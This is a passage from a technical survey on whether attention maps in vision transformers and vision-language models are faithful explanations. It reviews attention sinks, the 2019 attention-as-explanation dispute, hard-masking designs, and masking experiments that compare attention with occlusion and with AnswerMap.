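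In four models, this edit changed the map far more than the answers, with accuracy moving by at most three percentage points. Before the edit, the brightest image token was never inside the object's box. Afterwards it was inside in 72% of cases for InternVL3.5-8B and 47% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 16% for Pixtral-12B. The freed attention mostly went to the text sink, which contributes almost nothing, so attention to the other image tokens didn't rise sharply as it did for the second patch in the two-patch example.

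Gemma 4 is an exception because most of its layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of recent tokens. The question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink, so a few image tokens serve as sinks instead. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size, and they dominate the output of those attention layers. The same edit barely changed Gemma's maps but disturbed its output more than it did the outputs of the other models with strong sinks. Deleting the bright background spots from a map without testing them could therefore hide tokens that the model uses.

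It is still unclear how much information sinks encode in general. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found global information in them, whereas *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that sinks from the CLIP vision encoder were largely the same across images.

One remedy is to give the model extra tokens, called registers, that represent no patch and can absorb this attention. *OccamToken* (2026) describes some versions that require training and others that work on a finished model. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robot model's attention had collected on a few image positions with abnormally large position embeddings. One of these embeddings had a length of 313, against an average of 22. After the developers added registers and other spare tokens, the attention map followed the bag of popcorn the robot was reaching for. They had no evidence that the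 robot completed more tasks.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about these problems in 2019, mostly using models that classified text. These models predated transformers or were built differently. Most ran a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word while updating a running state, and then used attention to average the resulting states for a classifier.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights agreed with other measures of importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the effect of leaving out each word was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation was 0.05 to 0.14.

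Jain and Wallace changed a model's attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely altered the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but concentrating them on "was" gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that a map can't show why the model answered as it did if a very different map would have produced the same answer.

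For patients whom the model classed as diabetic, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the medical notes were decisive. Attention also agreed much better with gradients when the model processed each word separately before the attention step. On film reviews, the correlation rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the attention layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the classifier again, which is a form of attention blocking. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights did contain some information. But in 84–90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest this is partly because the evidence was repeated across the text.

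They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. For 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half the documents. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder mixed only neighbouring words, and after far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. This is good evidence that mixing between words, and not just the attention step, had separated the attention weights from the original inputs.

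### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead generated new weights separately for each text, by shuffling or automated search, without training a model to produce them. For an average film review, they could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output, so their success was not surprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

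Their first experiment replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the model. On two news-related tasks, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Changing the weights on such tasks is a poor test of attention, because the model barely relies on it. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

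They also retrained the original model from different random starting points to see how much its attention weights varied without any deliberate change. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights for that group less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights would help a different model. They trained a simple network that processed each word without its context and combined the results using weights from outside the network. The "adversarial" weights came from a new model they had trained to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores.

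| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they were not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four. However, this test measures whether the weights pick out words useful for the task, not which words the original model relied on.

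The adversarial model also supports part of Jain and Wallace's case, because it matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention, although the difference was smaller than when they adjusted attention for each text separately. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the test is too lenient, because copying the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes the new model towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce clearly different weights. Attention maps may therefore be interchangeable mainly in simple classification.

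### What carries over to transformers

The claim that attention weights don't measure effects still holds, because it follows from the arithmetic of the two-patch example and applies to any attention layer. The finding that gradients often improve the ranking also holds, and Liu and colleagues later saw the same in transformers.

The claim that one can rearrange the attention weights almost freely depended much more on the models and tasks. Those models had only one or two final attention layers, and on some tasks equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones. In a vision transformer, attention runs in every layer and is the only route from the patches to the class token. Changing the weights in an early layer also changes the queries, keys and values in all later layers. Serrano and Smith themselves warned that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently.

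Mixing is probably a worse problem in transformers because every layer mixes tokens again. A map from the last layer has the same problem as a map placed on top of a recurrent network, and having many heads complicates it further.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute by separating plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model does. Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2019 paper draws that distinction but is less conclusive. It says that earlier work had left largely unanswered whether high attention weights lead a model to its prediction. Kadem and Zheng's advice to use attention to generate hypotheses and then test them by intervention is sound.

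### Models that can use only the selected regions

Some researchers build models that can't use anything outside the attention map, instead of asking whether the map is faithful. Multiplying the final features by the map doesn't achieve this, because those features already contain information from the whole image.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the mask before the features mix. A first transformer processes the full image, divides it into object parts and background, and marks each patch as kept or hidden. A second transformer makes the prediction. It blocks all attention to and from the hidden patches in every layer, so they cannot send information to the visible ones. Training both transformers together improves the selection along with the classifier.

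The tests covered 200 bird species, both in ordinary photographs and on unfamiliar backgrounds. They also covered cats and dogs, after the model had been trained on images that showed dogs mostly outdoors and cats mostly indoors. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is for whichever of these two animals the model classified less accurately.

| Version | Birds, ordinary photographs | Birds, unfamiliar backgrounds | Cats and dogs, harder group |
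|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft mask, with weights between 0 and 1 | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Mask applied only to the final features | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| One part, without the training terms that shape it | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |

Masking early accounts for most of the gain. Making the mask binary adds less, but only a binary mask guarantees that hidden patches have no direct influence on the second transformer.

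The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of mask. The first transformer processes the whole image, so the background can still affect the answer by changing which patches are selected. For example, the first transformer might keep a bird's head when the background is water and the tail when it is land. The second transformer could then infer the background from which part it received. Aniraj and colleagues mention this risk in earlier methods, and their training terms encourage consistent object parts, which should make it harder for the model to learn to encode the background this way.

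A selected region can also contain misleading evidence. On chest X-rays, one of the eight parts covered the centre of the chest, where drainage tubes often appear but a pneumothorax rarely does. Removing it raised the area under the curve from 65.9 to 67.3 for the hardest group (50 is chance), but lowered it from 92.1 to 90.6 overall.

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* applies the same idea to a convolutional classifier. A separate network produces a mask M, and the classifier receives

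M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ noise

where x is the image and the noise has the same mean and spread as the image's pixels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy was 68.0% with the mask and 70.2% for an ordinary classifier. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100 the cost was higher, with a fall from 75.5% to 67.0%. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, the masked version did better, at 60.0% against 57.2%.

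This mask is only nearly binary. Where M is 0.1, a tenth of the original pixel's signal remains, so information can leak through the soft edges. The same classifier also makes a prediction from the full image, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If the two predictions differ, something outside the mask probably affected the full-image prediction.

In both designs, the selected region is sufficient for the masked prediction once the mask is fixed. It may still include patches that make no difference, and finding those requires hiding parts of the region and measuring how much the score drops. This sufficiency is guaranteed only for the new model as trained, so it can't be used to determine what an existing transformer relies on.

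## What masking experiments say about attention maps

An experimenter can test an existing transformer's attention map by hiding the regions it marks and measuring how much the score drops. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with vision-language models, with widely different results. In one, hiding the most attended part of a photograph changed fewer answers than hiding a random part. In another, doing so cut accuracy by 47 percentage points.

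The studies disagree partly because they test different properties of attention maps. Suppose someone asks a VLM for the colour of a small flag on a ship. The attention map locates the object if it is brightest on the flag. It locates what the model uses if hiding the bright area lowers the answer's score. It predicts a correct answer if similar maps accompany right answers more often than wrong ones.

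A map can have any of these properties without the others. If the model answers "red" because most flags in its training data were red, it may attend to the flag even though hiding the flag doesn't change the answer. If the model relies on the flag but misreads the colour, the map is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

### Finding the object

*AnswerMap* (2026) presents a method of the same name that builds a map from a VLM's own answers, and compares this map with attention. It works as follows:

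1. Cut the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips, usually eight of each.
2. Show the model one strip at a time, without the rest of the image, and ask whether the thing in question is in it.
3. Turn the logits for "yes" and "no" into p, the probability of "yes".

4. Score the cell where row i crosses column j by multiplying the two probabilities:

   M(i, j) = p(row i) × p(column j)

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 for the third row and 0.8 for the fifth column, the cell where they cross scores the product, 0.72. Another cell in the third row scores 0.09 if its column has a probability of 0.1. A map of 64 cells takes 16 forward passes, compared with 65 for hiding one cell at a time. The method needs only the output probabilities, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol.

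AnswerMap shows each strip alone, so it tests whether a region is sufficient, while occlusion tests whether it is necessary. If the object appears twice, in different rows and columns, the map also wrongly highlights the two empty cells where those rows and columns cross. Very thin strips show too little for the model to recognise anything, and the maps become much worse when K reaches 40.

*AnswerMap* asked Qwen3-VL-4B to point to objects described in words and measured how often each map ranked the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, where chance is 0.5. On 800 descriptions, the AnswerMap method scored 0.82, the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer, Gur and Wolf 0.66, occlusion 0.65, and raw attention averaged over heads 0.38. *AnswerMap* attributes raw attention's low score to attention sinks, which keep the map almost the same whatever the description.

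Attention can probably do better than that 0.38, which comes from a layer the researchers had selected in advance as the best. The last layer scored 0.46 on the same test, and the selected layer scored 0.63 on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B.

The model could locate the objects, since the point it gave fell inside the true box around the object 94.5% of the time. The weighted centre of its attention map fell inside the box 40.0% of the time, no better than the middle of the picture (40.5%). The weighted centre can understate how well the map locates an object, because a few attention sinks can pull it away from the object.

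Comparisons with human eye movements give a similar result. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models with people searching for an object. Attention maps from the language layers of Qwen and Gemma were a worse match for where people looked than the models' explicit answers were, although the maps changed in the right direction when the goal changed.

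Attention maps are no better at locating the relevant region in medical images. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, studied MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, on chest X-rays. They averaged the attention from the last text token over all heads and layers 10 to 20, then kept the tenth of the map with the highest attention. On 637 images, these areas covered 3.7% of the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding, 4.2% of a shifted copy of the box, and 5.2% of a random box far away.

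To check their measures, they compared maps from two chest X-ray classifiers with radiologists' outlines on another 643 images. Both classifiers' maps scored far better than shuffled maps, so the measures can detect a map that finds the disease. But the classifiers were convolutional networks, and their maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, so this check can't show whether a transformer's attention maps would also score well.

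The contrast is also smaller than it sounds. The brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, and 20.9% of the map's total was inside it. For raw attention in a version of MedGemma with every layer fine-tuned, the figures were 42.9% and 21.4%. The original MedGemma's brightest point fell inside the outline only 7.2% of the time.

Other studies located the object by examining attention in particular layers or heads. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the relevant part of the image. In LLaVA-1.5, the first layer spread attention almost evenly over the image, and layers 6 to 11 gave the image little attention. Layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small areas that usually matched the marked evidence. Models from the Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families showed the same tendency.

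This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the brightest token is often a background sink. Suppose 20 evidence tokens each receive 1% of the attention on the image, five sinks receive 10% each, and 759 other background tokens share the remaining 30%. The average evidence token then gets about ten times as much attention as the average background token, but the five brightest tokens are all background. Liu and colleagues had to remove such isolated bright patches before they could use the maps. They replaced any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average.

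*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) traces the useful part of the map to a few heads. In its examples, the model has to draw a box around a described object, and the attention averaged over all heads concentrates on that object. Leaving 20 particular heads out of the average removes most of this concentration. When the researchers disabled those heads in the model, it drew the box in the wrong place. This shows that the model needs those heads to locate the object, but it doesn't show what would happen if the object's pixels were missing.

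A box around the object is a poor standard for judging whether a map is faithful. Kumar S and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the object's box. This was not due to a lack of influential tokens, since in Qwen-2.5, restoring the most influential token after blurring the image recovered 80% of the lost score on average. They did not measure attention, but their result still casts doubt on using the box to judge attention maps. If a model relies on tokens outside the box, a faithful map should mark those tokens and will look wrong to a person.

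### Finding what the model uses

*AnswerMap* includes a deletion test that compares several maps on the same images. The researchers took questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, deleted the eight highest-valued of the 64 cells (12.5% of the image), and asked again. TextVQA's questions are about text in photographs, and GQA's are about objects and their relations. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

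| Map used to choose the cells | TextVQA, grey fill | TextVQA, blur | GQA, grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 54.0 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 49.0 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 36.5 | 17.1 |
| Raw attention, selected layer | 18.8 | 19.3 | 3.0 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random cells | 8.2 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, raw attention found cells that mattered about twice as often as random choice did, but on GQA it did no better than random. Weighting the same kind of attention by its gradient recovered much of the difference, as the earlier arithmetic on weights and values would suggest.

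AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less certain. In the three other models tested, the two methods scored within one percentage point of each other on TextVQA, so AnswerMap's main advantage is that it needs a quarter as many passes. It also builds its map from the model's responses to a new question about each strip. These responses don't show how the model produced the original answer, so the deletion test is needed to connect the map to that answer.

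Sadanandan and Behzadan compared attention with masking by hiding each of the 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recording the drop in the answer margin. This gave an occlusion map the same size as the attention map, and they computed the rank correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that hiding patches with more attention tended to lower the margin less.

| Model | Images | Rank correlation |
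|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | PadChest | −0.098 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in five layers | PadChest | −0.050 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | PadChest | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PadChest | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | PadChest | +0.137 |
| MedGemma | VinDr-CXR | +0.061 |

The value of −0.098 is reliably below zero (95% confidence interval −0.121 to −0.075), but the relation is very weak, and its sign was positive on a second collection of X-rays. LLaVA-RAD's positive value means little because that model hardly used the image. The safer conclusion is that averaged attention has almost no relation to the occlusion map, not that models attend to regions they don't use.

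Other kinds of map also did badly on this test. When the researchers ignored the sign of the margin change, the correlations with the occlusion map in MedGemma were −0.26 for both raw attention and attention rollout, −0.24 for gradient-weighted attention, and −0.28 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The paper gives no such correlation for the two classifiers, so there is no example of a map that passes. The occlusion map may therefore be part of the problem, because hiding one small patch at a time understates signs of disease that cover a large area.

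The occlusion map also shows why finding the disease and finding what the model uses need separate tests. In Qwen3-VL, 19.8% of the attention on the image lay inside the radiologist's box, compared with only 3.1% of the occlusion map, which measures how much the model relies on each region. In MedGemma, the box contained less of the attention (8.7%) than of the occlusion map (14.8%).

The best evidence in favour of attention maps comes from selected heads. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed two VLMs pictures that contradict common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and then gave them the words "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowered "moon" to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%.

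One experiment applied the logit lens to the output of every attention head at the last position and counted how often each head favoured the common-sense word or the word that matched the picture. Only a few heads, mostly in the final layers, strongly favoured either word. The 20 heads that most favoured the word matching the picture gave 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with an average of 22% across the model.

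In the next experiment, the researchers used attention maps from these 20 heads to find the most attended image tokens. They set those tokens to zero and measured how often the common-sense word had the higher logit. In LLaVA-NeXT, this share was 27% with the full image. It rose sharply once they had removed 10–30% of the tokens and levelled off at around 80%. Removing tokens chosen by gradient had a smaller effect, and removing the same number of random tokens changed little.

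This random control is imperfect because its tokens were scattered. Attended tokens tend to form a block, so deleting them can hide a whole object that scattered deletions would leave mostly visible. In a second test, which deleted no tokens, the researchers outlined the object that contradicted common sense in each of 20 pictures and divided the average attention inside the outline by the average outside. In Gemma 3, the median ratio was 4.4 for the selected heads, 1.7 for gradients and 0.9 for random heads.

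These heads seem to have a narrow role. When Ortu and colleagues suppressed their attention to the image on ordinary questions about whether an object was present, accuracy didn't change, although removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. A map from these heads would therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses for ordinary questions, and an experimenter would have to select heads again for each kind of task.

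The largest effect appears in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026), which added an attention module to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model writes a sub-question, then the module attends to the image and returns 32 vectors that the model uses in its next reasoning step. Training rewarded the module for producing an attention map close to one from a separate image-text model, but only when the final answer was correct.

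The map was tested on V*, a set of questions about fine details in images. Accuracy was 83.8% on full images, 77.7% after masking random regions, and 36.5% after masking the same number of the module's most attended regions.

The map finds regions that the model needs. But the result isn't evidence about the ordinary attention inside Qwen3-VL, because the map comes from the new module. The result also doesn't fully show that the answer depends on the module's attention. If the module has learned to mark the object named in the sub-question, hiding those pixels would make the question unanswerable for any model. Masking the same regions for the original Qwen3-VL would show how much of the 47.3 points is due to the questions.

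### Scoring regions and words together

A VLM's answer depends on the question as well as the image, and a region may matter only in combination with certain words. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, propose a measure of this, which they call Synergistic Faithfulness. Each explanation method has to rank both the image patches and the words of the question. Let f be the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers hide the top-ranked share k of the patches, of the words, and of both, and compute

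syn(k) = f(both hidden) − f(patches hidden) − f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

Suppose the confidence is 0.9 on the full input, 0.3 with the patches hidden, 0.4 with the words hidden and 0.3 with both hidden. The result is 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. The words added 0.5 to the confidence when the patches were visible and nothing when they were hidden, so the model used the two together. The final measure averages this value and a matching one, computed by adding patches and words to an empty input, over many shares k.

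The study covered three VLMs and three sets of questions. These are the average scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.099 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 |
| Token activation map | 0.081 |
| Random ranking | 0.073 |

The top three methods are the ones labelled attention-based in the study, and their lead over random ranking is statistically significant. But none of them is a plain attention map. For example, AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the whole model, and only rollout uses attention weights alone. The lead is small, about 0.03, while a single method's scores typically vary by 0.10 to 0.14 between questions.

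Rollout does surprisingly well here, given that it barely beat random cells in *AnswerMap*'s deletion test. One possible reason is that the Synergistic Faithfulness score also depends on how well a method ranks the words. A method could lead by identifying the important words in the question while ranking the patches no better than other methods do.

Ky and colleagues designed the measure because ordinary deletion tests fail when the text alone is enough to answer the question, but their formula doesn't solve this problem. If the patches and the words are each sufficient alone, hiding either leaves the model's confidence at 1 and hiding both lowers it to 0. A perfect ranking then scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, the lowest possible value. The measure is useful for questions that need both image and text, so the choice of question sets matters. The researchers chose sets designed to limit what a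 model can guess from the text.

### Predicting a correct answer

Mann and colleagues found no detectable correlation between the sharpness of an attention map and the correctness of the answer in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, although people often trust an answer more when the map looks sharp. They measured sharpness by the map's entropy, which is low when a few patches get most of the attention, and by the number of separate bright areas. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas.

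Attention still contained some information about correctness. A classifier trained on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on a single layer's hidden state reached 0.956. Choosing heads by their effect on the logits helped Ortu and colleagues locate regions, but it didn't make the sharpness of attention a good predictor of correctness. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), which tests the same three models, reports that attention from such heads explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

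Individual cases help explain the zero correlation. In about 15% of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA, attention was concentrated on the relevant object. For example, the model might attend only to a chair and then answer that there was no chair. In about 22% of the correct answers, attention was scattered, usually because the question was about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining. Sharpness also doesn't measure where attention falls, so a map concentrated on a background sink counts as sharp.

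Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, and they conclude that attention is "causally necessary". The experiment doesn't establish this, because their significance test shows only that accuracy fell, and they report no results for masking the same number of random patches. They did compare the neurons they disabled with random neurons.

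Masking almost a third of an image is likely to do some harm wherever the mask falls. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, random masking lowered the score by 6.1 points. The models and questions were different, so we can't subtract that figure from the 8.2 or 11.3, but it shows that a random mask could account for much of the fall. The result also concerns the pixels under the attended patches, and showing that attention itself is necessary would require blocking attention.

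Attention to the correct region does not guarantee a correct answer either. Liu and colleagues found that the deep layers gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. They call this "seeing but not believing" and suggest that the language model's priors can override the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar cases, where attention is on the correct region but the text gives the object a wrong attribute. It also describes cases where attention misses the region and the model seems to guess.

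"Seeing" may be too strong a word for a high attention weight on the evidence, since the weight doesn't show that the evidence's tokens contained the right information or that this information reached the answer. As a partial test, Liu and colleagues used the deep-layer attention to highlight the evidence in the image and ran the model again. Accuracy rose in all four model families without any training. The models could therefore make better use of these regions, but this doesn't show that the original wrong answers relied on them. Hiding the evidence and checking whether the wrong answer changed would test that.

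The highest value on an AnswerMap, by contrast, is related to whether the answer is correct. Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" to 4,006 questions about whether an object was in a picture, and 223 of these answers were wrong. The map's maximum separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the curve of 0.833. Deleting the region the map highlighted reversed 69.5% of the wrong answers, while deleting a random region reversed 11.2%. Most of the wrong answers therefore depended on a particular part of the image, and a map can locate that part even when the object is absent.

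### Why the results disagree

The masking experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Source of the attention | Part hidden | Effect | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap*, TextVQA | All heads, one layer | 12.5% of the image | 18.8% of answers changed | 8.2% |
| *AnswerMap*, GQA | All heads, one layer | 12.5% of the image | 3.0% of answers changed | 4.5% |
| Mann and colleagues, LLaVA | All heads | 30% of patches | Accuracy fell 8.2 points | None |
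| Ortu and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT | 20 selected heads | 10–30% of tokens or more | Common-sense answers rose from 27% to about 80% | Little change |
| Zhu and colleagues | Module trained to attend | Most attended regions | Accuracy fell 47.3 points | 6.1 points |

The evidence is clearest that the choice of heads matters, because Ortu and colleagues compared selected and random heads in the same model on the same pictures and got ratios of 4.4 for the selected heads and 0.9 for the random ones. The choice should also matter because an attention weight leaves out what the value vector contributes, and selecting heads whose output favours the answer restores some of that information. Averaging over all heads mixes these few with many that do something else, including those that feed the sinks.

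Choosing a layer seems to help less. The deep layers did best in *Seeing but Not Believing*, but Sadanandan and Behzadan tried nine groups of layers and found the same poor overlap with the radiologists' boxes in all of them. In *AnswerMap*, the layer selected on 200 examples still gave a poor map in Qwen3-VL-4B. All three studies averaged over the heads in each layer, so a good layer might still help if combined with good heads.

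Training can improve an attention map, depending on the kind of training. After MedGemma was fine-tuned to answer questions, the brightest point of its attention map fell inside the radiologist's outline six times as often, but the map's correlation with the occlusion map went from −0.098 to −0.168. The map marked the disease more often without getting any better at showing which regions the model used. Zhu and colleagues instead trained the attention map itself and made the module's output part of the model's reasoning. Running their masking test on a version without the attention reward would show which of these two changes made the difference.

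The task also matters, since all the clear successes for attention come from tasks in which the evidence is in one place. Raw attention beat random deletion on TextVQA, where the answer is usually a piece of text in one spot, but not on GQA, where the model may be able to infer the answer from the rest of the scene. The questions in V* depend on small details, and the wolf pictures contain one odd object.

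When an image repeats evidence, the model may not need any single region, in which case even a faithful map will fail a deletion test. *AnswerMap* cites *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (Song et al., 2026) for the finding that attention's faithfulness varies between inputs. In many of that study's cases, no attended region was necessary by itself. An average such as −0.098 could therefore combine images on which attention is faithful with others on which it isn't, or on which masking one patch at a time can't show whether it is.

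Repeated evidence can't explain everything. *AnswerMap*'s deletion test used the same questions and hid the same number of cells for every map, yet raw attention did much worse than occlusion. The choice of fill explains even less. Replacing grey with blur changed no method's result on TextVQA by more than 1.3 percentage points, and Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation on PadChest with any fill they tried.

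The selection of heads and the type of task are therefore the most likely causes, but they vary together across the studies. One could separate their effects by selecting heads on one half of TextVQA and one half of GQA, mapping those heads' attention on the other halves, and comparing the result with the average over all heads. Hiding equally compact random regions would provide the control that several of these experiments lack.

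## Using attention to decide where to mask

A weak attention map can still save time if masking is used to check the regions it highlights. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on TextVQA, hiding the most attended cells changed about twice as many answers as hiding random ones. Masking the most attended regions first should therefore find an important region sooner than masking in random order. "Attention-seeded localisation" describes this family of procedures, but the published versions differ and have no agreed name.

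A complete version has eight steps:

1. Fix the internal score, run the model on the full image and save the attention weights.
2. Choose the asking tokens, which are the tokens whose attention the map will show, and choose the layers and heads.
3. Discount attention sinks.
4. Threshold the map and group the remaining patches into regions. These regions are the seeds.
5. Add candidate regions that attention did not pick.
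6. Hide each candidate and a matched control for it, and record the score drops.
7. Grow, shrink and combine the regions that have clearly larger drops than their controls.
8. Stop by a rule stated in advance.

### Choosing the asking tokens and heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much the choice of asking tokens affects which heads a researcher selects. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six pictures, asked about one picture, and ranked the heads by how much attention each gave from the asking tokens to that picture. The asking tokens were the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the words of the answer. The question either named an object ("Find the truck") or asked about a position in the strip, and the strips contained either comics or photographs. Each of the 12 combinations produced a set of 100 heads,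 about 9% of the model's total.

| What changed between two sets | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Asking tokens | 49 (median) |

Changing the query tokens changes about half of the attention heads selected, so a list of "visual heads" from another paper may not suit a new experiment unless both use the same query tokens and type of question.

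Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model needed these heads by stopping each set from attending to the image while the model answered multiple-choice questions about photographs. They scored each set by how much the probability of the correct option fell, minus the fall when the photograph was unrelated to the options. The two sets found from the words of "Find the truck" questions scored 0.116 and 0.126. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer averaged almost exactly zero.

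Only these two sets had an effect that remained significant after correction for testing 12 sets, partly because they had more controls. They had 250 random sets each, while the other ten had only 20 each, too few for any result to pass the correction. The other two sets found from question words also beat all 20 of their controls, but no set found from the last prompt token did.

A further test came closer to locating a region. The researchers showed the model a grid of four pictures and hid one from the selected heads. For all eight sets of heads found from question or answer words, hiding the picture with the answer cut the probability of the correct option by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another picture did. For the sets found from the last prompt token, the difference was at most 0.007.

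The heads that attend most to the image overall are a poor choice, since blocking the top 100 had no measurable effect (−0.002). The token positions the heads attend from also matter. Blocking one of the "Find the truck" sets only at the question and answer options had as much effect as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last prompt token had no effect.

Kadir and Sonntag also tried to steer the model's answers by forcing the selected heads to attend to a particular picture. No selected set did this better than its matched random sets. The random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84 on the steering measure, so the result of a comparison with only one of them would have depended heavily on which one was used. Kadir and Sonntag used very strong steering, as earlier work had done, and a small trial suggests that some selected sets may do better than random ones when the steering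 is weaker.

For most questions to a VLM, it therefore makes sense to use attention from the question's words and to select heads on separate images where the relevant region is known. The selected heads may still rank regions incorrectly. The experiments show that the model relies on these heads, but they don't show that hiding the patches the heads attend to will lower the score.

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, average over all the heads and choose the layer automatically. They measure how much the map changes from one layer to the next:

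Kᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log(pᵢ(j) / pᵢ₋₁(j))

Here pᵢ(j) is image token j's share of the attention in layer i. *AnswerMap* uses the map from just before the largest change between layers. This rule prevents an experimenter from picking the layer with the most pleasing map, but an attention sink that appears between two layers would also cause a large change. When a map averages over all heads, the choice of layer may not matter much. In *AnswerMap*'s TextVQA test, the last layer (18.3% of answers changed) did almost as well as the selected one.

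### Turning the map into a list of regions

Attention sinks can fill the top of the list of candidate regions with empty background. *Look Twice* (2026) identifies image tokens that act as sinks by unusually high values in a few particular dimensions of their hidden states. A simpler approach is to make a second map with a neutral request, such as "Describe the image", and divide the first map by it. Sinks stay bright whatever the question, so their ratio should be close to one. The strongest sink should still go on the list, since the image sinks in Gemma 4 contributed to the model's output.

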